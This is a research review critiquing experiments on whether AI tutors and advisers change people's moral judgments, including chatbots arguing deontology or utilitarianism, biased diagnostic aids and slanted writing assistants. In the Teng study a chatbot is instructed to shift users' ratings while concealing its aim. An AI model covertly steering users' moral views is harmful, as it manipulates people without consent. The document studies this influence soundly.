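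The two-week test complicates debriefing, because if learners are debriefed on the first day, the test can't show whether the quirk would have lasted without it. But learners who wait go two weeks without being told about the planted rule, and some will never return. The experimenters should therefore debrief everyone on day 14, whether or not they take the second test. They could also debrief a random half of the learners immediately and retest them with the others. That would spare half the sample the wait and show whether the effect of an immediate debriefing lasts.

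## Experiments with AI advisers that hold opposed moral views

Three experiments from 2026 gave people AI tutors that argued from different moral outlooks or in different directions, then checked whether the people had changed. Sensible people hold or once held the tutors' views, so none of these is a planted-quirk experiment.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design with two opposed tutors. The researchers built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rule-based tutor argued from deontology, the view that morality consists in following rules, such as the rule against killing. The outcome-based tutor argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

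The experiment began with 160 people, of whom 124 stayed in the final sample. They first judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the tutors. Participants discussed the same 20 dilemmas with their tutor and judged each one right after discussing it. They had 6,106 exchanges with the tutors, or about two and a half per person per dilemma. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

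### Two scores from twenty dilemmas

Lyu and colleagues scored the verdicts by process dissociation, a method psychologists borrowed from memory research. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, explain it with a dilemma in which a young mother carrying a child falls in front of your car and you are going too fast to brake. You can swerve, but then you will hit an old lady. Somebody who cares about outcomes will probably swerve, and somebody who refuses to cause harm will not.

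Counting how often people accept such acts doesn't show why they accept them. A person who would swerve may care a great deal about outcomes, or may just not mind hitting the old lady very much. The method therefore adds a second version of the story, in which a group of children is standing where the old lady was, so that concern for outcomes and reluctance to harm both count against swerving. The first kind of dilemma is called incongruent and the second congruent, and the full set has ten of each.

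The method assumes that a person's answer follows the outcomes with probability *U*. When it does not, it follows an aversion to causing harm with probability *D*. When neither applies, the person accepts the harmful act. This gives

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D$$

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *U*, the outcome score. Dividing the second line by 1 − *U* gives *D*, the rule score. The table shows both scores for an invented learner before her lesson and after three different lessons.

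| Constructed case | Congruent acts rejected | Incongruent acts rejected | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Accepts two more incongruent acts | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Rejects two more incongruent acts | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Rejects two more acts of each kind | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Before the conversations, the two groups had almost the same scores. Straight afterwards, learners with the rule-based tutor had rule scores 0.90 standard deviations higher than learners with the outcome-based tutor, whose outcome scores were 0.98 standard deviations higher. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 for rule scores and 0.73 for outcome scores.

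The immediate figures are not very surprising, because people gave those verdicts moments after hearing the tutor's case. Other researchers have found that verdicts change easily at that point. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), counterarguments from a language model completely reversed the judgments of more than 30% of participants, though no group heard human counterarguments for comparison.

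The figures from two weeks later are more convincing. Both groups had taken the test before and talked to a chatbot, so neither experience can explain a difference between them. The tutors' outlooks caused the difference, unless dropouts distorted the comparison.

It is less clear what changed in the learners. Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, gave 1,010 people nine of the ten standard pairs of dilemmas. They repeatedly split the pairs into two halves and checked whether people who scored high on one half also scored high on the other. Reliability averaged 0.30 for *U* and 0.33 for *D*, which is very low for a measure of individual differences, and the median correlation between any two dilemmas was 0.06. Kunnari and colleagues accept that averaging over many people can cancel much of this noise, so their criticism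 does not invalidate the group differences. But Lyu and colleagues describe the scores as moral inclinations, and an inclination ought to show up across many cases. If a person's answers to different dilemmas are so weakly related, a higher score may just mean that the tutor changed that person's mind about a few of them.

It is also hard to change one score without changing the other, because *U* is part of the formula for *D*. In the first experiment, the rule-based tutor raised *D* and left *U* roughly unchanged. The last row of the table shows that this pattern appears when people reject more acts of both kinds, including those that do no good on balance. Lyu and colleagues call the effect selective, but in their second experiment, learners with the same kind of tutor had clearly lower outcome scores than people without a tutor.

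### "Deep internalization" or remembered verdicts

Lyu and colleagues say the lasting effect suggests "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". They reason that people who had merely gone along with the chatbot would have returned to their earlier views once it was gone, and that two weeks is long enough to limit the influence of memory.

Learners saw the same 20 dilemmas all three times, so they could repeat earlier verdicts from memory. One dilemma in the standard set is whether to kill the young Adolf Hitler to prevent the Second World War, which people are unlikely to forget within two weeks. A learner who settled on yes after arguing about it with a chatbot could answer yes again just by remembering that verdict. In the constructed table, two changed verdicts raised the outcome score from 0.40 to 0.60, so remembering those two would preserve the entire gain.

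Verdicts on repeated cases are fairly stable even without a tutor. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) summarises a study in which people rated the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. On average, 49% of the ratings changed at least slightly, but only 14% changed so much that the person no longer made the same judgment. We can't tell from these figures whether people remembered their earlier verdicts or reached them afresh. Verdicts that a tutor has just talked someone into are probably less stable, but we should still expect some to persist on the same cases, even if the change is shallow.

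A learner who remembers the verdict that killing Hitler would be right may also sincerely believe it. But she might hold 20 separate verdicts without having adopted the principle behind them, and only testing her on new cases could reveal this. The researchers could have kept five pairs of dilemmas out of the conversations and added them to the final test. If the groups had then differed on the old dilemmas but not on the new ones, memory would be the likely explanation.

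The effect also faded more than the abstract's phrase "only slight decay" suggests. After two weeks, about three-fifths of the difference in rule scores and three-quarters of the difference in outcome scores remained. Lyu and colleagues add that the shift towards rules decayed while the shift towards outcomes stayed stable. The average rule score in the first group fell by 0.23 points, which was statistically significant, and the average outcome score in the second fell by 0.16, which was not. But the drops are similar in size, and a non-significant drop among 64 people is weak evidence of stability.

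### Do the policies count as new cases?

In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States to the rule-based tutor, the outcome-based tutor or no tutor, and analysed the answers of 274 of them. Everyone judged the 20 dilemmas and then considered 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, such as compulsory organ donation, a death penalty or a ban on most private gun ownership. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. The tutors did not help with these ratings, so participants answered unaided, though straight after the lesson.

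The tutors again shifted the dilemma scores. Compared with people who had no tutor, learners with the rule-based tutor had rule scores 0.77 standard deviations higher and outcome scores 0.75 lower. Learners with the outcome-based tutor had outcome scores 0.67 higher, and their rule scores did not differ significantly.

Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based tutor raised rule scores, which in turn made people more negative about the policies. This indirect effect was significant for agreement with ten of the 11 policies and for voting on all 11. The outcome-based tutor had no significant indirect effect for any policy. The researchers had expected this, because people who care about outcomes still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be.

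An indirect effect is the product of two numbers. For a policy of free choice on abortion, it was −0.52 points of agreement. Learners with the rule-based tutor scored 0.63 points higher on *D* than people without a tutor, so each extra point of *D* must have gone with about 0.83 points less agreement:

$$0.63 \times (-0.83) \approx -0.52$$

Random assignment supports the first number but not the second, which comes from comparing people who happen to have high or low rule scores. Kunnari and colleagues note that the psychologists who developed the moral version of the method found higher rule scores among more religious people. A devout participant might well have a high rule score and oppose abortion even without a tutor, but the calculation would still count part of her opposition as the tutor's effect.

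A direct comparison of the groups' policy ratings would avoid this problem. The article's main text reports only the indirect effects and puts the full mediation results in a supplement. The direct comparison could disagree with the indirect effects, particularly because the rule-based tutor also lowered outcome scores, which may have separately affected the ratings.

Most of the policies, such as compulsory military service, seem to be cases that learners had not discussed with their tutor. But three of them concern abortion, torture and vaccination, which the standard dilemmas also cover. If Lyu and colleagues used the standard set unchanged, learners had argued with their tutor about these subjects shortly before rating the policies. Abortion and vaccination showed the two largest indirect effects on agreement, though the effect for organ donation was nearly as large.

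Oddly, the effect also ran in the same direction for every policy. A principle against doing harm is a reason to oppose torturing terrorists, but not an obvious reason to oppose quarantine or gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that rule-minded people avoid endorsing anything that might violate a moral value, and so prefer to leave things as they are. A simpler possibility is that learners who had just practised saying no to harmful acts kept saying no. Every policy was new, so the ratings cannot separate a dislike of change from a habit of refusal. Including a few proposals to abolish existing laws would have helped.

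### A chatbot that argues towards the middle

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used one chatbot that argued in both directions. They recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and later excluded one because of incomplete data. They showed each participant eight mildly objectionable acts, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the conversation was about the act itself. For the other four, it was about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

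The researchers instructed the chatbot to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5 without revealing its aim. For a rating of exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It brought up considerations such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences to make people stricter, and the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure he was under to make them more lenient.

Participants' ratings of eight acts moved in the direction the chatbot pushed them and had not moved back when 47 of the participants rated the acts again about two weeks later.

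| Average immorality rating | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chat about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, through regression to the mean. A person who rates the manager 8 may be in a severe mood that day, or may have pictured an especially undeserving relative. The next time she rates him, that influence will probably be gone, and her rating will be closer to her usual one. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason.

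A rough calculation shows how large this could be. If *m* is the average rating and *r* the correlation between two sets of ratings, then someone whose first rating was *x* should on average give a second rating of

$$m + r(x - m)$$

Participants' first ratings averaged 6.06. Teng and colleagues do not give a suitable test-retest correlation, but in *How stable are moral judgments*, ratings of sacrificial dilemmas made a week apart correlated at 0.66. At that correlation, ratings that started at 7.48 should fall to about 7.00 and ratings that started at 3.19 should rise to about 4.17, even without a chatbot. These shifts would account for roughly two-thirds of the change in each direction after two weeks. The correlation comes from different people judging different cases, so the true share might be much larger or smaller.

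The steady average in the bottom row of the table could hide movement towards the middle, because that row mixes high and low first ratings. If the high ones fell and the low ones rose, the average would hardly change. Teng and colleagues' persuasion index has the same problem. For acts discussed with the chatbot, it counts any move in the chatbot's direction as positive, which nearly always means a move towards the middle. For the other acts, it counts only rises as positive, so opposite drifts cancel out.

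Teng and colleagues ran a further analysis to answer the objection. They divided the acts that participants had not discussed into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, and compared each set with the discussed acts that had started on the same side. Ratings of the undiscussed acts did not change significantly in either set during the five-minute chat. Ratings of the discussed acts did, and the difference between discussed and undiscussed acts was significant in both directions (p = 0.045 for leniency and p = 0.008 for strictness). The samples were small, but the analysis answers the objection well for the immediate effect.

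The comparison with undiscussed acts works less well for the lasting effect. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings of undiscussed acts that had started above 5 fell significantly, as regression predicts, while ratings of the discussed acts held steady. Teng and colleagues take the steadiness as a sign that persuasion lasted. But this pattern also means that the gap the chatbot had opened was closing, so the chatbot may have brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway. Measuring how much of its effect remained would require comparing the total change from the first rating to the follow-up in discussed and undiscussed acts with similar starting points, but the supplementary analysis splits that period in two. For strictness, the difference between the conditions in the second period was not significant.

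The punishment ratings are another reason for caution. When the chatbot argued for leniency, these ratings did not change significantly at either point, though someone who has come to think that favouring a relative is less wrong might be expected to want a lighter penalty for it. When the chatbot argued for strictness, they rose significantly only at the follow-up. The researchers reasonably note that their instructions to the chatbot targeted only immorality ratings, and that deciding on a punishment is a separate kind of judgment. Still, the chatbot may have mostly changed how people used one scale.

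Participants found the moral chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that discussed pets, from which Teng and colleagues infer that nobody noticed the manipulation. But people can like and believe someone they know is trying to persuade them, so asking participants directly about the chatbot's purpose would have provided better evidence.

Even if every shift were genuine, this experiment would reveal little about whether people absorb a chatbot's moral views. The chatbot's position on each case depended only on a person's first ratings, so it could defend the manager to her and also condemn the teammate who passes the ball only to his friends. It had no consistent moral view for her to apply to a new case. A tutor with a fixed quirk would provide a consistent view. Randomly assigning people to tutors with opposite quirks would also remove the regression problem, because severe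 moods would be equally common in both groups.

### Predicting a tutor from 1930

The third experiment used tutors whose outlooks differed by about a century. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to either Talkie, a language model trained only on English text published before 1930, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

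After a short conversation, participants tried to predict their model's moral verdicts. They saw the beginning of a sentence, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household. They guessed whether the model would call this good, bad or neither, and what reason it would give. Each participant did this for four sentences drawn from a set of 12, with up to three attempts at each and a score from 0 to 5 after every attempt. The participants who predicted best earned a bonus. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the 12 sentences.

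Yakura and colleagues tested whether this would change a common belief that people used to be more moral. Before using the models, participants in both groups thought that people a hundred years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. This perceived decline then disappeared among those assigned to the 1930 model, changing by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.08 points in the other group. The difference between the groups (d = 0.56) came from lower ratings of the past, since ratings of people today did not change.

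This was a change in a belief about history, and the model's answers were evidence for the new belief. If a model trained on old books produces answers that justify hitting a misbehaving child, a participant may well conclude that people in 1930 were less kind than she had imagined. She has not moved towards the model's view of hitting children and, if anything, thinks less of the people who held it.

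Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much insight they had gained. The average was 4.15 with the 1930 model and 3.43 with the modern one. The biggest differences were on whether the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present (d = 0.59) and whether it had shown them a new perspective (d = 0.44). There was no clear difference on whether it had made them reconsider their own values (d = 0.12). Many wrote that their core values had not changed but that they now saw how much moral judgments depend on the period.

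Participants predicted both models quite well, with average scores of 4.27 for the 1930 model and 4.43 for the modern one. Those assigned to the 1930 model also picked up some of its manner. The researchers used a basic version of that model to measure how probable each prediction would be as pre-1930 writing, and this group's predictions were more probable on average, although its members were trying to sound like the model. Skill at predicting a model had almost no correlation with self-reported insight (r = −0.03) or with the change in beliefs about the past (r = 0.08).

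Participants did not give their own verdicts on the 12 sentences before and after the task, so the experiment measured whether they could predict a view, not whether they came to hold it. Asking for these verdicts would be easy, and either result would be interesting.

Yakura and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison between the models. Talkie is much smaller than a leading modern model, writes in an older style and is worse at keeping up a long conversation. Participants also knew which model they were using, so they may have treated Talkie's opinions as historical curiosities and taken them less seriously than the same opinions from an ordinary assistant. The researchers therefore attribute their results to all the differences combined. They point out that Talkie's makers also released a model of the same design trained on modern web text, which would allow a closer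 comparison.

### Learning from a view that has reasons behind it

Of the three experiments, only Lyu and colleagues' shows that people with opposed tutors still judged differently two weeks later. Even if a better version with new dilemmas found the same differences, we still could not tell whether the learners had copied their tutors or learned from them, because both tutors had serious arguments. A learner who had never thought about the people who die when she refuses to act might reasonably give them more weight once a tutor mentions them. Another might be right to take the difference between harming someone and failing to help more seriously.

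The same goes for Teng and colleagues' chatbot. A fair-minded person should consider a wrongdoer's motives and whether anyone can repair the harm. If participants had overlooked these things when they first rated the manager, a more lenient rating might have been an improvement.

Lyu and colleagues' design could include an arbitrary quirk. In a hypothetical version, each tutor would also tell half its learners that a harmful act is worse in the morning, and the other half that it is worse in the evening. The final test would use new dilemmas set at both times of day. A good argument might explain why learners moved towards rules or outcomes, but not why they judged an act by the time of day. The experimenters could compare how often learners adopted the tutor's moral outlook with how often they adopted its quirk.

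## Experiments that plant errors, slants and false feedback

Several researchers have planted errors in AI systems and watched whether people picked them up, though nobody seems to have given an AI tutor a rule about mornings. Most used questions with known answers, such as whether a tissue sample shows a disease, so they could tell a copied mistake from an improvement. Some measured only compliance, which means following the AI's advice while it is on the screen. Others tested whether people repeated the AI's errors unaided or transferred them to new cases.

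### A diagnostic aid that was always wrong about one thing

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) invented a disease called Lindsay Syndrome and asked people to diagnose it from pictures. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Some participants learned that a picture with more dark cells than light was positive, and the rest learned the reverse. Everyone had to pass a practice round first.

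Some participants then saw a recommended label above each sample, supposedly from an AI but actually fixed in advance by the researchers. The labels were right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. No wrong labels appeared in the first ten samples, so participants had time to start trusting the recommendations.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the aid got an average of 2.2 of the ten samples wrong, compared with 0.7 for those without it. They made almost no errors on the other samples. The advice stayed on the screen throughout, so this was only compliance.

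The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone judged without the aid. While the aid was on, its users misjudged 35% of the 40/60 samples, against 6% in the other group. After the researchers removed it, its former users still misjudged 18%, against 5%. The aid had always been wrong about these samples, so the remaining difference of 13 percentage points amounts to a transmission rate of about 0.13.

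Five of the 25 samples were of a new kind, with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. The aid had never labelled one. People who had used the aid put an average of 2.9 of the five in the category that it had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples, and the others put 2.2 there. The difference, 15 percentage points, was about as large as on the old kind of sample. The method suits moral questions because it can detect a lean even when no answer is correct.

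The third experiment tested whether practice protects people. Each of the 197 participants judged 40 samples with the aid and 40 without it, in one order or the other. Those who began without the aid misjudged 7% of the 40/60 samples, then 37% once they had it, so the earlier practice had not helped them. Those who began with the aid misjudged 37% with it and 33% after it was removed, and they also leaned in the aid's direction on the half-and-half samples. By the end, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

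Vicente and Matute suggest that the remaining errors may have occurred because people needed time to start looking carefully again, or because they had learned a new standard for what counts as diseased. A third possibility applies to the half-and-half samples. In the second experiment, the aid put 40 of the 60 samples in one category, although only 30 belonged there. Its users might have concluded that this category was more common and chosen it when unsure. A planted-quirk experiment has some protection against this, because a learner who becomes harsher in general will rate both morning and evening wrongs more severely.

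The 2023 paper also goes too far in calling the influence long-term. Participants judged the last samples immediately after the assisted ones, and later versions of the task took about 14 minutes in total.

### Warning people beforehand

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task with different introductions to the aid. In the first of three experiments, they told one group that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The last experiment added a group that read the warning but did not have the aid.

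The table gives the error rates on the samples that the aid always got wrong. For the second experiment, the rates are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the aid | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Second (198 people) | No warning | 30% | 28% |
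| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third (243 people) | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no aid | 4% | 6% |

All the differences are in the same direction, but the evidence is patchier than the table suggests. In the first experiment, the groups differed significantly only in the second half of the assisted phase, when people with no figure were copying more and more errors. The groups did not differ significantly after the aid was removed. The second experiment gives the clearest support because warned and unwarned people differed significantly overall.

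The third experiment is weaker. The warning hardly reduced errors while the aid was on. After the aid was removed, warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly from each other, which is the comparison that tests a warning. Vicente and Matute still take the results as a sign that the warning worked, because unwarned users made significantly more errors than people who had never had the aid, whereas warned users did not.

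None of the three experiments showed that a warning reduces transfer. In the first, people chose the aid's category for 54% of the half-and-half samples when they were given no figure and about 45% when they were given either figure. In the second, the rates were 66% without a warning and 59% with one. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the third, both groups that had used the aid leaned in the aid's direction more than the group that had not used it.

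Knowing how often an AI errs also doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from copying its errors. In the first experiment, 17% of the recommendations were wrong. People given no figure estimated 22%, which was closer than either of the other groups' estimates, yet they copied the most errors.

### Learning a bias from a machine or a person

In the diagnostic task, people could follow the aid's label without looking at the sample. Glickman and Sharot prevented this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) by having participants answer first.

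The researchers showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad. A first group of 50 people classified 53% of them as more sad, a slight bias. An image-recognition system trained on those answers exaggerated the bias, labelling 65% of new sets as more sad.

New participants then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. Their first answers matter here because they gave them before seeing the AI's answer for that set. In the last block of trials with the AI, they first called 61.4% of sets sad, up from 49.9% before they began working with it, so they had picked up about three-quarters of its bias.

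Other participants did the same task with answers from people, and their own first answers did not shift significantly. The human answers were also less biased, at about 55% sad, so this comparison alone can't show that people learn more readily from machines. Glickman and Sharot then switched the labels. In the last block, participants answered "sad" 55.3% of the time when the AI's answers were labelled as a person's, and 54.6% of the time when people's answers were labelled as an AI's. Both the AI's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI seem to have contributed to the AI's influence.

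In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. After 30 trials with it, participants' own estimates were about 2 points higher than before, a transmission rate of only 0.08. In a follow-up with five blocks of trials, the bias reached about 5 points, or 0.20. Longer exposure probably explains some of the difference between these figures, and the task may explain more. Transmission rates this varied give little basis for predicting how much of a moral quirk people would absorb.

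An accurate algorithm cut participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought it had influenced them more than the biased one had, but Glickman and Sharot measured equally large influences. So people can learn truths and errors from an AI in much the same way, and asking them how much it influenced them is a poor way to find out which they have learned.

The faces and dots were new on every trial, so these experiments measured transfer. But the AI was still taking part, and participants had just seen its answer to the previous case. A third experiment came closer to an unaided test. Glickman and Sharot asked people which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, then showed them pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of these pictures. Afterwards, with no AI pictures on the screen,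 participants chose the white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. People who had looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

The question was factual, however, and some participants may have changed their answers because they treated the pictures as evidence of who does the job, even though the pictures were poor evidence. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether any of these effects last.

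### Advice for and against a stereotype

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the design with two opposed tutors. The researchers showed people photographs of strangers and asked them to choose the character traits that fitted their first impressions. Earlier raters had scored how strongly people associate each trait with men or women. Participants judged 24 faces alone, then another 24 with advice supposedly from an AI.

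Some participants received advice that always matched the stereotype, recommending typically male traits for men and typically female traits for women. Others received the opposite advice. In the first two experiments, with 203 and 191 people, the stereotypical advice strengthened the stereotypes in participants' choices, and the opposite advice reversed them.

Allan and colleagues also calculated how much of the AI's bias appeared in participants' choices. In the second experiment, the share was 0.46 for stereotypical advice and 0.29 for counter-stereotypical advice. They conclude that advice spreads less well when it challenges a stereotype. But participants favoured stereotypical traits before they had any advice, and this share doesn't subtract that lean, which adds to the first figure and takes away from the second. If we treat the two kinds of advice as opposite quirks of equal strength,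 the formulas for absorption and prior lean give

$$\frac{0.46 - (-0.29)}{2} \approx 0.38 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.46 + (-0.29)}{2} \approx 0.09$$

On this reading, both kinds of advice moved people by about 0.38 of the AI's bias, and a shared lean of 0.09 produced the whole difference. Some people may still have resisted the unfamiliar advice. Subtracting each group's starting point would help show whether they did.

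These figures measure compliance only. Participants could see the recommendations during every advised choice, and they did not complete another round without advice. We can't tell whether someone who chose "male" traits for a woman would have done so again an hour later.

In a third experiment, a short description of each person's character, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, replaced the bare list of recommended traits. The shares rose to 0.51 for stereotypical advice and 0.45 for counter-stereotypical advice. Only the second rise was statistically significant, so Allan and colleagues suggest that explanation helps most when advice runs against what people already think. This is fairly weak evidence, because the comparison is between two separate experiments that recruited people from different websites and asked them to choose different numbers of traits.

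### Slanted help with writing

A slant is harder to recognise than an error because sensible people may hold the same opinion. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A writing assistant suggested text that favoured one side. The posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions people gave in a survey afterwards.

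Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Science Advances* with 2,582 participants. People wrote about social and political issues while an AI offered slanted suggestions for completing their sentences, and their own attitudes moved towards the AI's position. Most did not notice the slant. Warning people before they wrote did not prevent the shift, and telling them about the bias afterwards did not undo it. The study measured attitudes on the issues people had just written about, so the result is closer to unaided repetition than to transfer.

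The most likely reason a warning would help with tissue samples and not with political opinions is that a warned person can check a diagnosis. She can ignore the label and look at the cells, and if most of them are light, she knows that the AI is wrong. A writer who accepts half a sentence about the death penalty has nothing similar to check, because the suggestion may be true and the slant may lie only in which truths the AI keeps suggesting. She has also put the argument into her own essay, where it can feel like her own idea.

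The two sets of results may also differ less than they seem to. The half-and-half samples were the only part of the diagnostic task where looking harder could not reveal the right answer, and there too nobody has shown that a warning helps. Moral cases are more like those samples than like the clear ones. If this explanation is right, telling learners that their tutor may hold odd moral views, as an honest consent form would, should do little to stop them absorbing a quirk. The failed debriefings also suggest that naming the quirk afterwards may not be enough to remove it.

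### Do reasons make a moral verdict more persuasive?

An AI tutor explains its verdicts, so it matters whether the explanations help persuade people. Two experiments compared moral advice with and without reasons, and their results conflict.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted a classic test of social pressure in which a person hears everyone else give the same strange answer before answering. They put 18 moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. One group answered alone, and another joined a video call with six actors who followed a script. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. It gave one group only a verdict and the other a verdict with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against common moral opinion.

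Venerina and colleagues report that people conformed more to the AI when it gave reasons (d = 0.80), about as much as they conformed to the actors. In interviews, people who had heard only verdicts tended to dismiss the AI. One called it "a soulless machine", and another thought its training was unfinished. Those who had heard reasons were more inclined to treat it as a guide.

The main result depends on an index that Venerina and colleagues describe inconsistently. The index measures how far a person's answers were from a set of "predicted" ones, and the researchers treat a small distance as strong conformity. That makes sense if the predicted answers were the AI's. But they say the predictions came from the group that answered alone, and someone whose answers were close to that group's would have resisted the AI. In that case, the result would be reversed, and bare verdicts would have moved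 people more. The researchers' interpretation fits their interviews, which they present only as illustration.

Participants said each answer aloud and also entered it on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed dramatically from the private ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. People evidently said things they did not believe to please the group, and felt little need to do this for a machine. Venerina and colleagues infer that reasons from an AI may produce deeper changes that outlast the conversation. They did not test this, because people filled in the form straight after hearing each verdict, so both answers measured compliance.

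Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used a single dilemma and far more people. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging whether this would be right, participants read a reply from ChatGPT that advised for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Some participants saw ChatGPT's argument along with the advice, and others saw the same advice without it. The researchers also told some participants that the reply came from a "moral advisor", without mentioning ChatGPT.

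The table shows how many of the 1,269 participants thought it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

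The advice had a very large effect, and adding an argument didn't increase it. For ChatGPT, the effect was 11 points smaller with an argument than without. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% interval from 25 points smaller to 3 points larger, so arguments can't have helped much. The results include only people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, so the effect is probably larger than it would be among less attentive readers.

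Participants rated the advice as more plausible when it came with an argument, but they didn't follow it more often. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas unpleasant, accept any advice as a way out, and justify it afterwards. If so, a learner's praise for her tutor's reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning changed her mind.

Part of the disagreement may come from how strange the verdicts were. People may take an answer that offends common opinion for a malfunction until they are given a reason for it. The stereotype experiments are weak evidence for this, since explanations seemed to help only when the advice was unexpected. But most people think it wrong to push the stranger, and 77% of those given unexplained advice in favour of pushing still went along with it.

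Repetition may matter more. Krügel's participants received one piece of advice from a source they had no reason to doubt, whereas Venerina's heard 12 peculiar verdicts in a session and had plenty of time to decide that the machine was faulty. Giving reasons for the verdicts might have preserved its credibility. The two experiments also differed in country, medium and the version of AI that participants had in mind. Until someone varies these factors within one experiment, the result from Krügel and colleagues deserves more weight, because their sample was much larger and their measure is easy to interpret.

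This result still concerns compliance with advice on one case. Reasons might matter much more for transfer, because a person who hears only "push him" has no principle to apply elsewhere. The diagnostic aid also gave no reasons, and its users extended its error to new samples, but those samples differed from the old ones in only one visible way. Moral cases differ in many ways, and a learner who saw only a tutor's ratings might never work out that the time of day had affected them. A planted-quirk experiment could test this by adding a group whose tutor gives the same skewed ratings without explaining them.

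### Random feedback about a person's own values

An experiment at Duke University came closest to planting something arbitrary in people's moral judgments. Researchers gave participants random feedback about their own values and presented it as coming from an AI. The feedback shifted participants' choices about which patients should get a kidney, and because it was random, the shift can't be due to any insight it contained.

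However, the feedback was a claim about the person, whereas a planted quirk is a rule about cases. Someone told that she cares a great deal about a certain value may try to live up to the description, or may trust the AI to have noticed something true about her, without accepting any new view about who deserves a kidney. The result shows at least that people complied with the feedback, so baseless information from an AI can change moral choices. Experimenters would have to plant a baseless moral rule to find out whether it can do the same and whether people would apply it to other questions.

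## How people pick up arbitrary rules and a teacher's style

A planted quirk can influence people only if they can absorb an arbitrary rule. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*. Without using an AI tutor, they taught people to use the dots on dice to decide who should live.

### Saving hostages by counting dots

Participants imagined that kidnappers were holding two groups of strangers and would let them save one group. Each group was shown as a die with small figures of people inside its dots. During training, both dice always had the same number of people, but in different numbers of dots. For example, twelve hostages might appear as two dots of six people on one die and four dots of three on the other.

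After each choice, some participants learned whether it was "correct". For one group, the correct choice was always the die with fewer dots, and for another it was always the die with more. A third group got no feedback. After 30 choices, everyone made 20 more with new pairs of dice and no feedback.

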